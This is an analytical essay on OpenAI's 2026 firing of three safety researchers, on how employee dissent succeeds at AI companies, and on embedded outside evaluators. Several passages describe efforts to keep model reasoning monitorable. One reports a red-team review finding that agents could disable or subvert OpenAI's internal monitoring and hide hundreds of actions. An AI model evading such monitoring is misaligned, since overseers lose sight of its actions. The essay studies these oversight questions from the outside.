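Korbak and Balesni were especially worried that models would become harder to monitor. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and people can read them for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. A different design might let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody could read it. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

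In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

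Meanwhile METR was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, with Korbak as its technical contact at OpenAI and Greenblatt as a contractor. Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

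On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

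OpenAI issued a first statement on 1 October and a staff memo on the 7th, which The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* quotes. The researchers published their letter on the 8th, and OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The two accounts compare as follows:

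| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information; safety concerns had nothing to do with it | Balesni believes it was for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it outside established procedures | They never gave any to anyone outside the company |
| Korbak and METR | OpenAI doesn't link the dismissals to communication with METR | OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
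| Signal | Staff had no approval to use it, but this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| The executive's email | The access itself wasn't the problem | OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly accessed it. She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
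| The leak to The Information | OpenAI has not publicly named them as the source | They were not the source and don't know who was |
| Anything further | A significant breach of trust beyond what their letter covers | They heard rumours about a memo at board level, but OpenAI never raised it with them |

It is undisputed that OpenAI questioned the three researchers during a leak inquiry and then dismissed them, that Korbak and Greenblatt used Signal while working together on the METR investigation, and that Wang opened an executive's email she wasn't meant to read. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted the researchers' statement that they received no written explanation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

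Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts conflict most sharply over METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports both Korbak's version and OpenAI's statement that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", which OpenAI made without giving specifics. Either whoever dismissed Korbak gave him a reason that the company no longer stands by, or he misunderstood or misreported the reason. A letter of dismissal would probably have settled this.

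The researchers' own letter is mostly an internal critique. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had acted in line with OpenAI's mission and its working norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators, preserve the monitorability of its models, and protect open discussion with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. This was easy to do, since it had already said it supported everything the letter asked for.

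On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, according to Constantin's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026). They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

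The lawmakers described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" who were dismissed for sharing information with an outside group. The researchers give a slightly different account, saying they were doing their assigned work and disclosed nothing confidential. The difference could matter in court, because whistleblower laws don't usually cover disclosures to a private evaluator.

OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer. It did reply to an August letter from Casar about the Hugging Face attack, but he called that reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The signers were in the House minority, so they couldn't compel an answer in November. Committee chairs in the new Congress will be able to issue subpoenas.

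### Telling retaliation from discipline

Four kinds of evidence would help most, but none proves the case alone, because how well a company followed procedure doesn't establish whether its motive was good.

The first question is whether OpenAI had a written rule that forbade the researchers' actions at the time. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but it has not published the ones it relied on. The researchers say that OpenAI was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI said that nobody had approved Signal, which does not establish that a rule banned it, and a ban on discussing model designs with outsiders would be a separate rule. Anthropic gave its staff more definite instructions that autumn, when it told them to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had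 a similar written rule and could show that the researchers ignored it.

Comparing how a company treats critics and other employees who did the same thing can help show whether it punishes dissent. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 OpenAI employees had used Signal with outside researchers, that five of them were outspoken critics, and that the company dismissed three of the 20. If it had chosen the three without regard to criticism, the chance that all of them would be critics is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or a little under 1 per cent, so there would be strong grounds to suspect that criticism influenced the choice.

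But the calculation assumes that the 20 did roughly the same thing, and they may not have. The loudest safety critics at an AI company often have jobs that involve the most contact with outsiders, so they have more chances to share too much. The inquiry could also distort the numbers. Investigators looking into a leak about model designs would naturally start with staff who had campaigned on that subject, and if they inspect only critics' phones, they will find breaches only by critics. OpenAI also questioned other people, and details of what it found on their phones and how it responded would be more useful evidence than any further statement about trust.

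Written reasons given at the time of dismissal would matter because a company can't easily change them later. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to provide any, since most private employers in California can dismiss staff without explanation. Its public reasons have been general and have expanded over time, from mishandled information to a pattern of misconduct and then to a breach of trust that the letter doesn't mention. Lawyers often treat changing reasons as a sign that the first one was false. But a company trying to protect former employees' privacy might also say very little at first and add more when those employees publicly dispute its account.

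An independent review would help most with the privacy problem. OpenAI's own security team investigated, and nobody from outside is known to have checked its findings. The directors could ask a law firm to read the messages and the policies, compare how other staff were treated, and publish only its conclusion. OpenAI hired a firm for this kind of work after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. The firm would have to be free to report that the dismissals were wrong, and the researchers would need a chance to answer the charge they say they have never heard.

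| Evidence | What is known about the 2026 case | What would change the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule in force at the time | OpenAI says yes; the researchers say the rules were still forming | The dated text of the policy |
| Equal treatment | Not known | What happened to others who did the same |
| Written reasons | None, by the researchers' account | A dismissal letter, or notes of the meetings |
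| Independent review | None known | A report by someone OpenAI doesn't control |

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this evidence whether it retaliated. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. That record is relevant because the exit agreements show that OpenAI was once willing to use money to keep critics quiet, and it has lost other safety staff in disputed circumstances. But Aschenbrenner's and Beiermeister's dismissals are disputed too, so counting them as proven retaliation assumes much of what needs to be shown. OpenAI holds nearly all the missing evidence and could release some of it without naming anyone else, so its silence should count somewhat against it. However, privacy law and the risk of a lawsuit give even an innocent company reasons to say little.

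### Why a fair dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, and anyone who saw the evidence would agree, the remaining employees haven't seen it. They know that three colleagues who worked with outside safety groups, argued for more openness and criticised the company lost their jobs on the same afternoon. An employee who does similar work has to guess which of these activities would put their own job at risk.

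Suppose an OpenAI employee is due to earn shares worth $1 million over the next few years and would lose them if she were dismissed. In September, she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that talking frankly to an evaluator would get her fired, an expected loss of $1,000. In October, she thinks the chance is one in fifty, which raises the expected loss to $20,000. Everyone benefits slightly if the conversation goes well, but she alone takes the risk. She may still talk to the evaluator, but she will probably say less.

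Fear spreads further among staff when the company explains less. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed people for describing unreleased model designs to outsiders, an employee could avoid that subject and feel about as safe as before. When the reason is vague, everyone who resembles the three researchers has cause to worry. Even when a company can't discuss individuals, it can publish the rule. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups, and this request may therefore do more for the people still there than the researchers' arguments about their own cases. OpenAI also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but staff would find that more reassuring if they knew what the company counts as a good-faith mistake.

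The evidence that people have gone quiet is weak. Korbak says colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang warned staff they "could be next, without being told why". Both have an interest in the claim, but they are also the people a frightened colleague would be likely to tell. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's staff, who normally argue in public about almost everything, had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid or thought it improper to discuss three former colleagues.

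In November more than two dozen sources told Axios they were worried about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some insiders argued that the companies should stop new training, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The dismissals didn't silence everybody. But the article doesn't name the employees, and they took their concerns to journalists, who can't examine a model or stop a launch. OpenAI would have been better placed to act on what the employees knew. If a dismissal makes staff distrust the company's own channels, the company can end up with less warning of problems and no fewer leaks.

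Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors that started work with OpenAI that month, may not be a safer route for staff who want to raise concerns. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but an employee who is already afraid of her managers is unlikely to want them to receive that request.

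## When dissent changes a decision

Dissent is effective when it changes a decision, its timing, its terms or the rules for later decisions. If the engineer persuades her managers, they might cancel the Thursday release, postpone it to the following week, or limit it to a few trusted customers. They might also go ahead as planned but agree to finish this test before any future launch.

A reversal is the most visible success, but a change of rules can be worth more. Google's 2018 ban on AI weapons grew out of a dispute over one contract and applied to later ones for more than six years. However, companies can easily undo such changes, as Google's staff found in 2025. Some outcomes fit two grades. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to train the underlying model further, so for that model the decision was closer to a delay.

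Whether dissent changes a decision doesn't show whether it was right, and the results of the decision are a poor guide too. A fair judgement of the engineer depends on what she knew when she objected. Suppose her test has a 2 per cent chance of finding a fault, and the fault would be bad enough to justify a week's delay even at those odds. Then, on average, 49 out of 50 justified delays will turn up nothing. If staff win four such delays a year, they will wait an average of twelve and a half years for one that finds a fault, and by then their managers will probably have stopped listening.

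The dissent also has to be part of the reason for the change. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli call whistleblowing effective if the wrongful practice stops at least partly because of it and within a reasonable time, which for the engineer means by Thursday.

### How managers hear an objection

In *The money or the morals*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) found that employees raising social issues influenced managers more with moral language than with financial arguments, especially when they tied it to the organisation's own values or mission. Employees tend to think they should make the financial argument. The study is probably the most direct test of internal critique so far. It used a series of surveys and an experiment, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where David Mayer teaches. The issues included protecting the environment, expanding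 health care and reducing poverty. Mayer thinks the moral approach works because managers expect to feel guilty if they refuse.

Ethical Systems (2016) posted slides in which Mayer summarised five then-unpublished studies. The business case had no effect. Moral language sometimes helped, and was most persuasive when it fitted the organisation's mission and values. The effect seems modest, because his chart's scale runs only from 5 to 6. In the American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), Mayer adds that the employees who tried to make changes were lower-level, and that many succeeded.

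At an AI company the effect could easily be weaker. Most of the issues Mayer's team mentions involve asking a company to support a good cause, while the engineer is asking hers to give up a launch date. Guilt also depends on the manager feeling that a refusal would betray the mission, so a manager who believes the company serves its mission by releasing models can refuse without guilt. Mayer's co-author Scott Sonenshein advises employees to listen closely to what their company says about its values, both internally and publicly, according to Rice Business. The engineer's difficulty is that she and the product manager have both done this already.

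In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris used one field study and two experiments to examine how managers react to different kinds of suggestion. Employees make challenging suggestions to change or unsettle an accepted way of doing things, and supportive ones to preserve it. Managers rated people who made challenging suggestions as worse performers, endorsed their ideas less, and saw them as less loyal and more threatening.

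Any objection to a launch challenges a decision, but an employee who argues from the company's mission also supports something her managers say they care about. If Burris is right, she should do better by presenting the unfinished test as a way to keep the company's promises than by calling the release process broken. This is an inference, because Burris didn't test arguments from company values. His results also suggest that she could get the delay and still receive a worse appraisal.

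In the laboratory study *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone was told to play devil's advocate. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. A company that appoints someone to argue against every launch, hoping to avoid the friction of sincere dissent, may therefore get less of the benefit.

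The experiment measured how people thought, not whether an organisation with money at stake changed a decision. The result is still a good reason to invite the engineer to the launch meeting instead of asking a colleague to present her concern.

### Power and dependence

In Near and Miceli's theory, which is largely about power, whistleblowers are more likely to succeed when they are credible, have good evidence and hold some power over the organisation, and less likely when the organisation depends on the practice they want to stop. Much of the research on this relies on surveys, in which people may misjudge their own influence.

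Their subject is wrongdoing, and many AI releases that worry staff are lawful, but their point about dependence applies well here. An AI company depends much more on releasing models than on the wording of its severance agreements, so staff should expect far more resistance when they challenge a release.

Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan's *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) comes closest to the AI industry, drawing on about a decade of worker activism. They divide the reporting of harm into identifying it, deciding what to do and responding. Workers claim a say in the decision on three grounds: the technology affects them, they should control what their labour produces, or they know the system closely. The engineer's claim rests on knowledge of the system. A Google researcher who doesn't want to work on weapons has a claim based on control over what her labour produces,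 even if she knows no more than her managers.

The cases Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied are a good guide to what AI workers argue. They are less useful for estimating how often workers win, because protests that become public aren't a random sample of objections. Most of the cases also predate the companies' safety frameworks.

### Seven conditions and thirteen cases

These studies and the earlier cases suggest seven conditions that might help:

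- The critics can cite a checkable standard, meaning a text or measurement that their managers would read in the same way.
- They object before the organisation has committed itself.
- The organisation can't easily replace them or go ahead without their work.
- Hundreds of staff take part.
- Somebody senior, with influence over the decision, agrees with them.
- Somebody outside the organisation backs them with evidence or legal authority.
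- Yielding costs the organisation little.

Several of the marks in the table are debatable. "Unchanged" means that the decision stood when it mattered.

| Case | Result | Checkable standard | In time | Hard to replace | Hundreds | Senior ally | Outside backing | Cheap to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Unchanged | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
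| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Delayed, then new rules | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Challenger, 1986 | Unchanged | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Reversed at renewal, new rules | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly |
| OpenAI staff against the board, 2023 | Reversed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Unchanged | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
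| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Reversed | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's non-profit control, 2025 | Other terms | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| GPT-4o testers, 2025 | Unchanged, then new rules | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft and Israel's military, 2025 | Other terms | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI monitoring emails, 2026 | Unchanged | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
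| Classified work at Google, 2026 | Unchanged | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Delayed | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Partly |

In every case where the decision changed, the critics had hard-to-replace staff on their side, a senior ally or outside backing. None of the unsuccessful critics clearly had any of these, though Google's staff came close in 2026. The biologists, the Maven protesters, OpenAI's staff in 2023 and the Astra testers had influence inside their organisations or professions. The people who objected to OpenAI's exit terms, to its restructuring and to Microsoft's work for Israel's military had much less influence, and got results after journalists published evidence or state attorneys general became involved.

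Having many supporters had little effect by itself. More than 600 people signed the letter about classified work at Google but did not get what they asked for. Microsoft's petitioners saw a change only after the Guardian published its evidence, while Daniel Kokotajlo helped end OpenAI's exit terms largely by refusing to sign them. The number of supporters seems to matter most when the company would struggle to replace them, as at OpenAI in 2023.

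Objecting early matters most when a decision is hard to undo, as when a company publishes a model's weights. It matters less for a contract or a severance agreement, which the company can amend at any time. An ordinary release is in between. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but it couldn't take back what the model had already told people.

Critics can lose even when an organization would give up little by yielding. They failed to stop the Challenger launch and the GPT-4o update, although either delay would probably have been short. The outcome is easier to predict when the organization would give up a lot, because critics then usually lose. In the five cases of that kind, they won only in 2023, when OpenAI would have lost nearly its whole staff by refusing them.

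None of the losing critics had a fully checkable standard, but a critic who has one can still lose. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without the ASL-4 tests its 2023 policy had promised. When a journalist asked why, a spokesperson called that policy "outdated" and cited a later revision that had replaced it.

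A company can also keep a standard but make it easier to meet. After Jan Leike said that OpenAI had not honoured its promise of computing power, Sam Altman reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. But the original promise was for superalignment, while the new one was for safety measures in general, which can include much more of a company's ordinary work.

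AI may also change which staff are hard to replace. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and junior roles made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and hiring managers increasingly wanted judgment and autonomy. The paper doesn't discuss dissent, but if the trend continues, an agent may do a task within hours of a junior engineer refusing it, while a senior researcher who checks the agents' work could become harder to replace.

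### How much the comparison can bear

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so thirteen cases are too few to separate their effects. Anyone who marks the conditions also knows how each case ended, and may therefore find a senior ally after a success and overlook one after a failure. A better test would have one group mark the conditions without knowing the results and another group grade the results.

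Reporters also hear about failed objections more often than successful ones. An engineer who gets a deployment delayed after a ten-minute conversation has no reason to call a newspaper. Suppose staff at one company raise 100 objections in a year and 30 change something. If reporters learn of one success and ten failures, the success rate among reported cases will be 9 per cent instead of 30. The true rate could therefore be much higher than the famous cases suggest, at least for small decisions.

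Companies may also change course for reasons other than dissent. Public incidents had probably made OpenAI's leaders more cautious before they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and that case may not have involved dissent at all. Elon Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure from critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Critics can also influence a company without getting credit, because executives rarely say in public that an employee changed their minds.

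These problems make it unwise to give any condition a numerical weight. The evidence that outside backing matters is easier to trust, because Microsoft's president credited the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI acknowledged its talks with the attorneys general.

### Evaluators inside the company

Internal critics often lack confirmation of their concerns. Journalists and attorneys general usually learn of a problem late, but embedded evaluators, who work inside a company without being its employees, could confirm a concern much sooner. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can speak directly to employees and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments".

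The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring could have used an outside review of it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI used to watch its own agents for misbehaviour. They concentrated on what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They had access to the company's code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

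The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review shows that outsiders could find serious faults in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks, though it doesn't prove the two employees right, since they may have had other weaknesses in mind. If OpenAI had invited the evaluators in the spring, the employees might have had evidence to attach to their emails.

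OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently. OpenAI had accepted more openness before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers OpenAI and three other companies, states that METR knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the report. The public summary of the pilot gives no such assurance.

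Anthropic agreed to more generous terms in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms, and Apollo's agreement has the most detailed ones on talking to staff.

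| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One person from each | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and monitoring settings, with an escort on site | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Publication | A broad summary | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto | Two reports |
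| Redactions | OpenAI could make them, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose them | Only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Talking to staff | About a dozen interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, with limits on publishing what they say |

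METR had already judged redactions at Anthropic. In its first review of a company risk report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance, and in a later review METR (2026) also assessed whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons. But at that time METR depended largely on what Anthropic chose to show it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for a review of the February 2026 report. With access to internal systems, METR can look for documents it didn't know to ask for.

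### What evaluators can't see

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR. Withholding architecture matters most for dissent, because an employee who shared Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni's worry about designs that hide a model's reasoning couldn't freely show METR such a design. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors. It says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the need is great enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The employee would therefore first have to convince someone at the company that her concern was serious.

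OpenAI's November programme is narrower. METR sets its own priorities, but only within an assessment of misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey that included internal incidents. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check is the part of an evaluator's job most useful to someone making an internal critique.

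Balesni recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, he heard the company negotiating small improvements in access with outside auditors and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He cited Altman's September promise of employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI later signed agreements that didn't include access to Slack, its internal messaging system. It told the American broadcaster NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

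### Whether staff can speak freely to them

On paper, Anthropic staff can speak fairly freely to METR. The company encourages them to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, which should help prevent leaks. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Encouraging people to talk doesn't guarantee privacy, though. An employee would want to know whether her manager can find out whom METR met, and what happens to her if she and her manager later disagree about what counted as architecture.

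Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and an honest evaluator would want to check such claims anyway. But employees usually turn to outsiders because their company disputes what they say, and in those cases OpenAI is unlikely to confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm the information and explain how this limits its conclusions. Asking for confirmation may also help the company narrow down who talked, especially if only a few people knew the information.

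The October dismissals make these details more important, because Korbak says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. Employees who get permission to speak to an evaluator now have reason to ask for it in writing, with a list of the subjects and messaging apps it covers.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners are not chosen by the bank and report to an authority that can penalise it, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators and can presumably decline to renew an agreement. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which helps, but it still needs the access and computing credits that companies supply.

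An embedded evaluator can't stop the engineer's release. METR can publish findings about Anthropic, but it has no power over launches, and its work takes time. It didn't publish its review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report until 5 November. An evaluator who heard about the unfinished test on Monday might still help by asking the launch managers for the results. The managers could answer that the test ends next week, but the evaluator could eventually publish an account of what they did.
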